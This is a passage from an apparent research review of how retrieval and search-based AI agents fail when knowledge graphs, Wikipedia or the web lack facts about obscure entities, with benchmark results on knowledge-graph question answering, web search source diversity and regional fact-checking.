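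*Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) examined 50 of 1,063 questions that had two retrieval failures, one by an ordinary dense retriever and one by a method that learns which passages belong together. The needed passages were in the collection, but in about 40% of cases at least one was outside the top 100 results, so reordering those results could not have helped. In about 30%, the needed passage was in the top 100 but stayed too low in the ranking. In the remaining 30%, it was lost among passages about popular entities.

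These percentages suggest that asking for more results would recover only some of the missed passages, though fifty cases is a small sample. Taghavi and colleagues add that very long result lists can make a language model's answers worse. The percentages can't be combined with those from *FAIR-RAG*, because the two studies used different systems and questions.

A dense retriever returns the nearest entries even if none is relevant, so its results don't show an agent when an entry is absent. A keyword search for a distinctive name is more informative. If no result contains the name, the index probably has no entry under that spelling, though it may have one under another.

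*Re:CAP* (2026), which examines gaps in the results of RAG systems, gives an example of a wrong guess misdirecting later searches. A question mentioned a line with stations called Williamsburg and Main Street, and asked when the ocean next to that state began to open. The system's first search missed the passages it needed, about Newport News and Virginia. The system guessed that Williamsburg was the one in Brooklyn and searched for the geology of the coast near New York. After two rounds, it had found half of the passages it needed, while a search without follow-ups found three-quarters.

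## Question answering on knowledge graphs with facts removed

An agent can match a name to the right entry and still fail because the entry lacks the needed fact. Researchers study this problem by asking systems the same questions before and after deleting known facts from a knowledge graph. They give each system the starting entity along with the question, so errors in matching names don't affect the results.

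### Walking from entity to entity

*Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with a question about the time zone of Apple's headquarters. An agent such as Think-on-Graph, a common baseline in this research, starts at Apple and lists its relations, such as founder, headquarters and chief executive. A language model picks "headquarters", which leads to Cupertino. The agent then lists Cupertino's relations, picks "time zone" and arrives at Pacific Standard Time.

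If the graph doesn't contain Cupertino's time zone, the first step still works but the second has no link to follow. The agent may give up, explore other entities connected to Cupertino, or answer from the model's memory. Systems that translate the whole question into one database query have fewer ways to adapt, because the query runs correctly but returns nothing.

### Deleting the facts a question needs

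Xu and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of two test sets that use Freebase, an older open knowledge graph. WebQSP has mostly one-step questions, and ComplexWebQuestions has questions that need more steps. For each question, they listed the facts on the path to the answer and deleted each one with a probability of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. When they deleted a fact, they also deleted any other link between its two entities.

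At the 40% removal level, Think-on-Graph's accuracy with GPT-3.5 fell from 76.9% to 63.4% on WebQSP and from 47.2% to 37.9% on ComplexWebQuestions. GPT-3.5 without a graph, prompted to reason step by step, scored 62.2% and 38.8%, so the incomplete graph gave Think-on-Graph almost no advantage. ChatKBQA, which writes a single query, dropped from 76.5% to 39.3% on ComplexWebQuestions.

Newer models score higher but can also lose the benefit of the graph when facts are removed. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) ran Think-on-Graph with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after the same kind of deletion. It scored 78.6% on WebQSP and 74.1% on ComplexWebQuestions, about the same as GPT-5.5 with no graph (79.1% and 74.0%). With the full graph, it scored 86.2% and 78.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still gained from the incomplete graph on ComplexWebQuestions (68.2% against 62.8% with no graph)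 but not on WebQSP.

These scores mix the ability to infer missing facts from the rest of the graph with the language model's ability to recall them from training. If nothing else in the graph implies Cupertino's time zone, the system can succeed only through recall.

### BRINK: deleting only what can be inferred

*What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRINK, a test designed to measure reasoning separately. It deletes a fact only if the remaining facts imply it. For example, it may delete the fact that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother but keep the facts that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's parent and that Jaxon is Jeremy's child.

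To find such facts, a program called AMIE3 searches the graph for rules, such as "if Z is X's parent and Y is Z's child, then Y is X's sibling". It rates each rule by its confidence:

confidence = cases where the graph contains the conditions and the conclusion / cases where it contains the conditions.

If 1,000 pairs of people meet a rule's conditions for being siblings and the graph records 600 of them as siblings, the rule's confidence is 0.6. The researchers kept rules with a confidence of at least 0.3. This threshold is low, but a sound rule can have low confidence when the graph is incomplete. They then deleted facts that follow from the rules, kept the facts that meet the conditions, and had GPT-4 write a question about each deleted fact.

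Some of the inferences are likely but not certain. For example, one rule infers the currency of the film *Annie Hall*'s budget from the film's country, a place in that country and the currency used in that place's economic statistics. To check whether the questions could be answered, the researchers gave GPT-4o the relevant facts and rules. It answered 90% to 94% of the questions correctly, depending on the graph, so most of them are answerable, but not all.

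The Wikidata version of BRINK has about 4.6 million entities and 20.5 million facts. The researchers deleted 32,101 of those facts, or 0.16%. The table gives F1 scores on this version, with entity names visible. The baseline results come from Zhou and colleagues, and El Khatib and Difallah added their own system, Explore-over-Graph.

| System | Trained on this kind of question | Full graph | After deletion |
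|---|---|---|---|
| StructGPT | No | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Plan-on-Graph | No | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Explore-over-Graph | No | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Think-on-Graph | No | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| RoG and GNN-RAG | Yes | 0.78–0.79 | 0.62–0.68 |
| G-Retriever | Yes | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Removing 0.2% of the graph cut the scores of StructGPT, Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph by about half. These three untrained systems used GPT-3.5, so newer models might do better. The scores of RoG and GNN-RAG fell by between 14% and 21%. G-Retriever's scores hardly changed, but they were already low.

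Training helps partly because the training and test questions come from the same graph and the same rules. On a smaller graph, RoG did worse than Plan-on-Graph at inferring symmetric relations from incomplete data, such as concluding that B is A's sibling because A is B's sibling. Zhou and colleagues suspect that RoG had overfit to the patterns in its training questions.

In about 70% of failures, the system did not retrieve the facts that implied the answer. In the other 30%, it retrieved them but answered wrongly. When asked for the actor Ian Holm's spouse, one system retrieved the fact that linked Holm to Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage".

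A single score can also hide a missing entity. Many questions have several correct answers, such as all of a person's brothers, and BRINK deletes the fact behind only one of them. Zhou and colleagues tested the Generate-on-Graph system on a graph of family relations with names replaced by numbers. After the deletions, the share of questions for which it gave at least one correct answer fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. But among those questions, the share in which it included the answer whose fact was missing fell from 0.96 to 0.28. An agent asked for botanists in Tbilisi could likewise return only correct names but omit Kapanadze, and the user would have no reason to suspect an omission.

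*GR-Agent* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, describes an agent that searches for indirect routes to the answer. It first lists chains of relations leading from the starting entity, such as "parent, then son", and can extend them if they don't reach the answer. It then fills in the entities along each chain and answers from the results. Without training, it performed about as well as the trained systems on two smaller graphs.

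### Which missing facts do the most harm

*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of relevant facts, and compared different ways of deleting those facts. The main experiment deleted up to 30% of the facts in each graph. One method chose facts at random, and another started with the most common relation. A third deleted facts that involved the question's entity but not the answer, and a fourth deleted the facts closest to the answer.

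The table shows how many F1 points the systems lost. Negative numbers mean that deletion improved the score.

| Systems | Random | Most common relations | Around the question's entity | Next to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained models | 1.9 to 4.5 | −5.2 to 2.7 | −24.1 to −1.2 | 11.9 to 12.2 |
| Three graph prompting methods | 7.0 to 10.1 | 5.3 to 11.2 | −0.7 to 4.2 | 10.3 to 13.8 |
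| Three graph agents | 6.8 to 12.1 | 5.8 to 8.9 | 2.3 to 3.9 | 11.4 to 19.8 |
| Four language models given the facts directly | 5.4 to 11.1 | 3.8 to 7.4 | −0.5 to 3.0 | 13.3 to 21.3 |

Removing facts next to the answer hurt every system most. This is partly unavoidable, because the systems are given only the remaining facts, and the answer's name disappears if every fact that mentions it is removed. Removing facts around the question's entity did little harm and sometimes helped, apparently because these facts can distract a system from the useful ones. NSM, an older trained model, gained the most, at 24.1 points, but it had scored only 46.7 with all the facts.

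The deletions that did no harm in this test may do harm in a larger graph. In the Apple example, the link from Apple to Cupertino involves the question's entity but not the answer. Wang and colleagues' language models received all the remaining facts in the prompt, so without that link a model could still read that Cupertino is on Pacific time and guess that this was the answer. An agent exploring all of Wikidata would have no link to follow from Apple to Cupertino.

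For the four language models that received the facts directly, deleting facts next to the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest. The drop was 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 on questions with one. A model has few other facts to use when a person is thinly documented, so the results for small graphs are probably closer to Kapanadze's situation.

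### Asking the model for the missing fact

A system can try to fill a gap in the graph while answering a question. Generate-on-Graph, built by Xu and colleagues, takes the missing fact from the language model's memory. The new fact normally lasts only for that question, unless someone writes it back into the graph.

It explores the graph like other agents, but when it finds no direct answer, it can use the language model to generate a new fact. In the Apple example, it first uses BM25 to select related facts it has already retrieved, such as Cupertino being in California. The model then proposes a time zone several times, checks its proposals and keeps the most likely one. If the proposal names an entity the system hasn't visited, the system must also match the name to an entry, which can fail in the same ways as entity linking.

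With GPT-4 and 40% of the needed facts deleted, Generate-on-Graph scored 80.3% on WebQSP and 60.4% on ComplexWebQuestions, against 71.8% and 56.1% for Think-on-Graph. But generating facts contributed little to this advantage. When Xu and colleagues switched off that step on ComplexWebQuestions, the score fell only from 50.6% to 48.6%. They attribute much of the system's strength to its broader search of the graph.

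Generated facts can also mislead the system. With 80% of the needed facts deleted, the GPT-3.5 version scored 34.4% on ComplexWebQuestions, below the 38.8% GPT-3.5 scored without a graph. In MissDiag, Generate-on-Graph lost 19.8 points when facts next to the answer were missing. The two other agents using the same small language model lost 11.4 and 11.6 points.

This approach is least suited to obscure people such as Kapanadze, because model memory is weakest for them. The model may still propose an employer, as models did for made-up entities, and it has no independent evidence for rejecting a wrong answer when it checks its own proposals.

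### Predicting the fact from the rest of the graph

Explore-over-Graph instead infers missing facts from patterns in the graph. It first works out which kinds of fact an entry ought to have, by looking at other entities of the same type. For an entity e of type t, it scores each relation r as

score(r, e) = F(t, r) / sum of F(t, k) over all relations k,

where F(t, r) is how often entities of that type have the relation. If the entries for people hold 50 million facts and 5 million of these are employers, "employer" scores 0.1. A language model chooses among the highest-scoring relations and those already attached to the entity.

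The system then predicts the value with a model that represents entities and relations as lists of numbers and is trained to give recorded facts high scores. It uses this model to score the entities in the graph as possible values, then passes the highest-scoring ones to the language model, which picks those that fit the question.

Both the type-based suggestions and the prediction of values helped. When the language model could choose only from the entity's existing links, its selections included the correct first relation for 80.2% of questions on WebQSP's full graph. With 40% of the needed facts deleted, this fell to 35.0%, but adding the type-based suggestions raised it to 77.9%. Switching off the prediction of values lowered the system's overall score on the damaged graph from 77.6% to 62.0%.

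How much the incomplete graph helped depended on the language model, and the benefit did not rise or fall steadily from weaker to stronger models. On ComplexWebQuestions with 40% of the needed facts deleted, Explore-over-Graph beat the language model alone by 1.6 points with GPT-3.5, 9.2 with GPT-4, 6.0 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.9 with GPT-5.5. On WebQSP, it led by 4.7 points with GPT-5.5.

Training the prediction model on Freebase took about five hours on a high-end graphics processor, and El Khatib and Difallah trained it separately for each version of the graph. Answering then took about 12 seconds per question and used up to a third fewer tokens than Plan-on-Graph. Predictions got worse as more facts were removed. The correct entity's average rank among the candidates fell from second on the full graph to 15th with 40% of the needed facts removed and 51st with 80% removed.

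For Kapanadze, the type statistics would correctly suggest that a person should have an employer. But the system would have only a few known facts to predict the employer from, so it might choose a large university that employed many other Tbilisi botanists. It could never choose an institute that has no entry. Even a correct prediction would be based on what is typical of similar people, not on a record of where Kapanadze worked.

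### Looking for the fact in text

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, describe a system, TGComplete, that searches Wikipedia articles when it reaches a missing link. It combines BM25 with a dense retriever, reads five passages and extracts a possible value. It rejects values that contradict the graph, such as a second date of birth, and scores the others as

0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × support.

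Agreement rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles that mention both entities close together. Support is 1 if a language model judges that the passages state the fact, 0 if it judges that they don't, and 0.6 if it is uncertain. The system accepts a fact that scores at least 0.5. Otherwise it searches up to twice more, and leaves the gap unfilled if no fact reaches that score.

The threshold is less strict than it appears, because a fact passes with a score of 0.35 + 0.39 = 0.74 if the language model is uncertain but enough articles mention both entities. A different language model, judging the accepted facts more strictly, found that the passages clearly supported only 16.8% of them on ComplexWebQuestions and 11.7% on WebQSP. The figures for Generate-on-Graph were 2.3% and 3.5%.

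On four sets of 300 questions, TGComplete and Generate-on-Graph were about equally accurate. The largest difference was 4.3 points in TGComplete's favour, which could be due to chance. Both systems used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the results might differ with stronger models. TGComplete took about 1.6 times as long per question as Generate-on-Graph, and between 24% and 50% of the facts it rejected were correct.

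### Correct facts that no passage supports

Because Kang and colleagues knew which facts had been deleted, they could separately check whether a supplied fact was correct and whether a passage supported it. Between 76% and 96% of the correct facts had no supporting passage, depending on the system and question set.

A poor search tool was not the cause. The researchers searched all 6,040 articles in their collection for any that mentioned both entities, then had a language model judge whether the text stated the fact. Many matches were accidental. For the fact that people speak English in Cyprus, the two words appeared together only in connection with the medieval king James II of Cyprus. Other facts were spread over several sentences or articles, or existed only as database entries.

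The gap was 81% to 93% for long-tail facts, 88% to 92% for common-sense facts and 94% to 100% for facts that depend on the database's own structure, so it was not confined to obscure subjects. However, the collection included articles on the entities the questions required, so the test did not include people like Kapanadze, who have no article.

Support was also a poor sign that a fact was correct. On ComplexWebQuestions with 40% deletion, 4% of the correct facts that Generate-on-Graph supplied had a supporting passage nearby in the text, as did 4% of the incorrect ones. On the same set, 15.2% of the facts TGComplete accepted matched deleted ones, against 2.6% for Generate-on-Graph. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that support is a weak sign of correctness. But the two systems proposed different facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking for support.

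The rejected facts reduced accuracy only slightly because the answers rarely depended on them. Of the 118 correct answers Generate-on-Graph gave on that set of 300 questions, 78 came from recorded facts alone, 36 came directly from the language model, and only four depended on a supplied fact that had no supporting passage.

The choice therefore depends on whether someone needs to check the agent's work. Under a strict rule, the agent would leave out Kapanadze's real employer if the only evidence were an undigitised staff list. Under a lax rule, it would include that employer but also invented ones. The gap might be smaller for a system that could combine passages or search the web, tables and library records, but Kang and colleagues tested none of these.

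### How deleted facts differ from real gaps

When researchers delete facts from a knowledge graph, they still know the correct answers and can compare results on the same questions before and after. This makes deletion useful for comparing systems, but the results are a poor guide to how much harm real gaps cause, especially for obscure entities.

The tested entities are usually well connected. In the graphs from which Xu and colleagues removed facts, the typical starting entity still had about 27 neighbours on ComplexWebQuestions and about 427 on WebQSP. They also dropped questions whose starting entity had no neighbours left, so the tests exclude the case most like a nearly empty entry. GPT-5.5 answered 79.1% of the WebQSP questions from memory. A model can often supply a missing fact about a well-known entity such as Apple from memory, but seldom one about a little-known entity such as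 Kapanadze.

Random deletion also spreads the gaps evenly, whereas Kronk's audit suggests that Wikidata's gaps follow patterns. Suppose each question requires two facts about one entity, and half the entities are famous and half obscure. Each fact is present with probability 0.9 for famous entities and 0.3 for obscure ones, or 0.6 on average. If a test deleted facts at random to match this average, both facts would survive for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions. With the uneven gaps, and assuming the two facts are independent within each group, both would be present for 81% of famous entities and 9% of obscure ones. The test would therefore overstate the harm to question answering about famous entities and understate it for obscure ones.

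BRINK keeps the facts that imply the missing one, but in an entry with few facts, the implying facts are probably missing too. El Khatib and Difallah acknowledge that random deletion and BRINK may both fail to reflect uneven coverage or gaps in the long tail.

Some tests use gaps that arise naturally. The IKGWQ dataset asks questions that need facts as recent as 2025, which an older graph lacks. Kang and colleagues found that Generate-on-Graph answered 13.5% of 200 such questions correctly and TGComplete 14.5%. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) reports 58.6% for Think-on-Graph with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. These gaps involve recent facts about well-known subjects, so they differ from missing old facts about obscure ones.

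*Answering Complex Questions by Joining Multi-Document Evidence with Quasi Knowledge Graphs* (2019) gives some evidence on missing entities. It collected 150 questions about subjects trending on Google, some of which had no Wikipedia page. As of January 2019, Wikidata had no entry for the answer to 29% of the questions. For another 21%, the answer had an entry, but no fact connected it to the question. Trending subjects tend to be new rather than obscure, and Wikidata has grown since then. Still, none of the deletion tests includes questions whose answer has no entry in the graph, so that a system has to find the answer in text or recall it from memory.

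## Whether live web search fills the gaps

When Wikidata lacks an entry or a fact, an agent can search the open web, where it may find people who have no Wikipedia article. A search might find Kapanadze in a herbarium's online history or a scanned obituary.

There is some evidence that live web search fills the gaps. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models describe 500 entities from real chatbot conversations, 238 of which had no Wikipedia page. Each search returned at most five results, and another language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 1. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 without search and 0.76 with it, and five other open models gained between 0.11 and 0.20. GPT-5.5 rose only from 0.85 to 0.86.

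These averages combine entities with and without a Wikipedia page, so they don't show how much search helped with the 238. Search also made some answers worse. GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only when searching improved its answer. That figure is probably too high, because it always takes the better of two answers and GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run. But it suggests that the small average gain is the net result of larger gains and losses.

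### News from nine Latin American countries

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared the news sources that language models and ordinary search engines return. They selected 1,901 events from GDELT, a database of news coverage around the world. The events involved Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador or Haiti, and dated from 29 April to 29 May 2025, after the models' training data ended. For each country, the researchers started with the 200 most mentioned events and the 200 least mentioned ones that had at least five mentions.

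A language model wrote one question about each event and translated it into Spanish, Portuguese or French. The researchers sent the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, keeping the first ten results, and to four models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked each question in English and in the local language, with the user's location set to the country of the event or to the United States. A "local" user asked in the local language from the country of the event, and a "foreigner" asked in English from the United States.

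One measure was the share of news outlets that came from the country of the event. The other was the effective number of outlets, which shows whether a system keeps returning to the same few. It equals 1/C, where C is the average chance that two outlets match when one is drawn at random from each of two answers by the same system. If the outlets match one time in 50, the effective number is 50, however many outlets the system lists in total.

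The table gives results for questions about the same country. The last column shows how the models' share of domestic news differed from the search engines' average.

| System | Effective outlets, local user | Effective outlets, foreigner | Domestic share, local user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 | |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 | |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 | −3.6 points |
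| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 | −11.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 | −9.2 points |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | −9.5 points |

Local users got the least domestic news from the models. On average, only 41.3% of the outlets search engines returned to them were domestic, and every model returned a smaller share. This pattern did not hold for other users. For people asking in English from inside the country, GPT-4o mini returned 5.9 percentage points more domestic news than the search engines, while Grok 3 returned 7.6 points less.

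In English, all four models used a narrower range of outlets than any of the search engines, but in the local language, Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku used a wider range than Google for local users. Kerche and colleagues describe Grok 3 as more diverse than the search engines in local languages, but on questions about a single country it was clearly more diverse only than Google.

The language of the question mattered as much as the switch to a language model. Google's effective number of outlets was 24 for local users and 80 for foreign users. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where every system gave local users more than half domestic news on average, and the domestic share tended to rise with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain, such as .br. Models that search the web therefore face a shortage of local sources that already existed.

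Some events had little to do with the country they were listed under. One example question, filed under Mexico, was about Kentucky Derby festivities in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest. Such cases lower the domestic share for every system, so the 41.3% may be too low, but they probably affect the comparison between systems less. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search differently. The study measured which outlets appeared but not whether the answers were correct.

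### Popular and obscure websites

Other studies suggest that AI search draws on less popular websites than ordinary search does. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, sent 4,706 English queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI systems that write answers from web pages. Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular websites, included 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results, compared with 81% to 86% for the five AI systems. More than a quarter of the sites cited by AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its results, did not appear among the first 100 ordinary results.

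There were exceptions. One version of GPT-4o could choose whether to search and often didn't. Only 81% of the sites it cited were in the top million, the lowest share of any system, but those sites were typically more popular than Google's, with a median rank of 1,124 compared with 2,352. This pattern reversed on product questions. On questions about recent American executive orders, both versions of GPT-4o cited much more popular sites than Google did.

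*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with 11,500 queries in December 2025. Sites in Tranco's top 1,000 made up 37.8% of Google's ordinary results, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of those used by Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI Overviews and Gemini were also less likely than ordinary search to use educational and government sites.

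However, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most popular sites and less often to the long tail of the web. They ran English queries set to 243 countries and measured popularity with a different list, from the network company Cisco, which counts requests for internet addresses. Grossman and colleagues found a difference of only 1.3 points for AI Overviews, so a change of list or queries could easily reverse it.

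The evidence from Aral and colleagues is also less clear than their conclusion. They report that 23.3% of the sites in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's list, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results, which would mean AI Overviews used slightly more obscure sites. But those percentages may count each site once, whereas the conclusion depends on how often the sites appeared. The evidence that Gemini uses less popular sites is stronger than the evidence of any difference for AI Overviews.

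### Why citing obscure sites doesn't mean covering obscure entities

These rankings measure the popularity of websites, not of the people or things their pages describe. A little-known blog may be about Taylor Swift, while the only page about Kapanadze may be on a large library's site. An agent could therefore cite many obscure blogs and still find nothing about Kapanadze.

The shift away from educational and government sites could even make obscure people harder to find, because universities, archives and public registers record many people whom commercial websites have no reason to mention. Grossman and colleagues found a similar shift in answers to questions about members of the US Congress and the candidates they defeated. AI Overviews and Gemini cited government sources such as congress.gov less than ordinary search did, while Gemini relied more on the fan site Fandom and on Grokipedia,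 an AI-written encyclopedia.

Less popular sources did not add much content in Kirsten and colleagues' tests either. The researchers listed the main ideas that appeared across the systems' answers to each query and calculated the share each system covered. Google's ordinary results covered 78%, and the AI systems covered 71% to 78%. Google's ordinary results covered more than AI Overviews on the queries where the systems agreed least, many of which were vague or ambiguous.

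For well-known subjects, it rarely matters which sites an agent reads, because many pages contain the same facts. Suppose k pages contain a fact and a search has a chance q of returning each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one page is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 0.3, an agent finds a fact on ten pages 97% of the time but a fact on one page only 30%. The formula assumes that the agent finds or misses each page independently, which overstates its chances because pages in the same language or on the same blocked site tend to be missed together. But it shows why a search tool can do well on ordinary questions and still fail on people like Kapanadze.

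None of the comparisons of cited sites tested obscure entities separately. Kerche and colleagues included little-reported events but did not publish separate results for them. The closest evidence comes from the 238 entities without a Wikipedia page, but these were drawn from chats, so they leave out entities that nobody mentioned.

### What limits an agent's search

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied the search logs of 613 people who donated their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. The table shows averages for prompts that led to a web search.

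| Platform | Searches per prompt | Results per search | Results per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 41 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14 |

These agents would normally never see a page that ranks fiftieth for every query. A search result can also be just a title and a short extract, as in Wu and colleagues' tests, so an agent may miss a name in the middle of a long page unless it opens the page.

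Agents narrow the sources further when they write their answers. ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages its searches returned and DeepSeek about 34%, and the cited pages tended to come from more popular sites than the uncited ones. This may partly explain GPT-4o mini's narrow range of outlets in the Latin American study, where the researchers could see only the sources it cited.

An agent also has to decide to search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3 searched on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. On the prompts where each model chose to search, searching raised GPT-5.3's factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. Even with search, both models scored lower on these prompts than on those they chose to answer from memory, so search did not make up for everything they didn't know.

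#### The index behind the search tool

Gemini searches Google, but much less is known about the other agents. The donated logs record which pages a search returned but not how the system chose them or whose index it used. Kerche and colleagues note that AI companies disclose little about their search systems, and that language models often reach the web through another company's search engine. More information may come from the European Union, which designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under its Digital Services Act in August 2026. OpenAI must now assess the risks of how ChatGPT finds and selects sources, and approved researchers can request data.

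The choice of search engine strongly affects the results. Grossman and colleagues compared Google and Bing on 100 queries, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. The average was 0.14. The score doesn't measure how much the two indexes overlap, because engines can index the same pages and rank them differently. Either way, the choice of engine affects an agent that reads only the top results.

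The logs show similar differences between agents. Reddit and YouTube were the largest sources of results in ChatGPT and Grok, but Amani and colleagues report that neither appeared in Claude's. Only DeepSeek's results featured Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. If the only trace of an amateur botanist is a Reddit thread, ChatGPT might find it while Claude could not.

#### Sites that block AI crawlers

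Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what to leave alone. One of its settings, Google-Extended, stops Google from using a site to train Gemini or as a source for Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that appeared in Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries each but were never cited by Gemini. All 21 used this setting.

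The sites that blocked Gemini included news organisations such as the BBC and Reuters, and the scientific paper sources Nature, Wiley and ScienceDirect. If the only paper naming Kapanadze's employer were on one of those scientific sites, Gemini could not cite it, even though an ordinary Google search could find it. Social networks such as Facebook and Instagram also blocked Gemini, so it could miss people whose main public record is there.

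According to Google, this setting doesn't affect a site's ranking in ordinary search or its use in AI Overviews. Yet AI Overviews were also less likely to cite sites with the block, even after Grossman and colleagues accounted for the sites' popularity and subject. They did not identify the cause. Sites that block Google's AI may differ in other ways, such as charging for access.

#### The language of the query

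A web search mostly finds pages in the language of the query. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested 500 English queries and their Chinese translations on Google and on Baidu, China's best-known search engine. Google's AI summaries cited 5,341 sites, only 179 (3.4%) of them in both languages. For the Chinese queries, only 3.2% of the sites cited by either Google or Baidu were cited by both. Baidu mostly cited its own services, such as its online encyclopedia. It gave AI summaries for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones.

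The low overlap exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a site that appears once counts as much as one that appears hundreds of times. The searches also ran from Milan, so Baidu's results may differ from those seen in China. The answers were fairly similar in meaning even though their sources differed. Most of the queries asked for general knowledge, which many sites in both languages cover.

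An agent asked about Kapanadze in English would probably search in English, though the best pages may be in Georgian or Russian. In the donated logs, most of the words in an agent's first search came from the user's message and the earlier conversation. Later searches were more specific and used more words from the results. An agent could therefore go on to search for the Georgian spelling, but only if its first results included a page that used it.

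Names remain ambiguous on the web, as they are in Wikidata. Kirsten and colleagues asked five AI systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, and the only mistake came from AI Overviews, which gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. An agent looking for botanists in Georgia in the 1930s could also confuse the country with the state, and people would be less likely to notice.

### Checking facts from six regions

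Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested whether looking things up helps models check claims from different parts of the world. They used 600 statements from news reports and fact-checks, 100 from each of six regions, half true and half false. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 rated each statement true, false or unclear, first from memory and then with a tool that fetched Wikipedia articles by name. The table shows accuracy, with "unclear" counted as wrong. In the study, the Global South is Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and the Global North is the other three regions.

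| Model | Memory, North | Memory, South | Wikipedia, North | Wikipedia, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 77.7% | 63.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.0% | 75.3% | 88.3% | 72.0% |

Access to Wikipedia lowered the overall accuracy of all three models, though only slightly for Llama 3.3. Every model also did worse on statements from the Global South, with and without Wikipedia. Coelho and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia access widened this gap. The gap grew from 14 to 29 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 3 points for Llama 3.3, but stayed at 19 points for GPT-4o.

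Most of the drop came from models answering "unclear" more often. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 184 statements from memory and 396 with Wikipedia, while the number it wrongly called true or false fell from 26 to 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "unclear" answers rose from 49 to 285, but its true-or-false verdicts were right 92% of the time under both conditions. The models seem to have answered "unclear" when they lacked evidence from Wikipedia, even for statements they had judged correctly from memory.

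That caution is reasonable when the model cannot check a claim. But if Wikipedia covers events in Africa less fully than events in North America, a cautious agent will more often decline to confirm true statements about Africa. Using Wikipedia, GPT-4o judged 19% of the African statements correctly, compared with 52% of the North American ones.

These results are weak evidence of how current agents would do with full web search. The models are from 2024, and their tool could only fetch Wikipedia articles by name, not search the news. The statements also predate the end of the models' training data, so the models may have already seen some of them, which would make answering from memory look better. Coelho and colleagues cite earlier research in which search tools did improve fact-checking, mainly on American political claims.

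In a third test, the researchers gave the models the news report or fact-check that each statement came from. Accuracy was at least 97% in every region, and the gap between North and South shrank to two points or less. The test was easy because, for each false statement, the models were given the article that had debunked it. Still, the results suggest that the models could judge claims from Africa nearly as well as those from Europe once they had the right document.

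## Product recommendations and lesser-known companies

When a user asks which payroll software to buy, the agent has to choose products as well as find facts, and a company it fails to find loses a possible customer. Neither the company nor the user is likely to notice. A fact-checking model can answer "unclear" when it lacks evidence, but a list of five recommended products looks complete even when others are missing.

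### 533 brands in five tiers

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, measured these omissions in about 37,000 runs in May 2026. They have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for Unusual, a startup that advertises that it helps brands sell more by changing how AI models perceive their products. Unusual has raised $3.6 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Unusual raises $3.6M to shape how AI models talk about brands* (2026). The researchers use their results to give marketing advice for each kind of brand, which is close to what Unusual sells.

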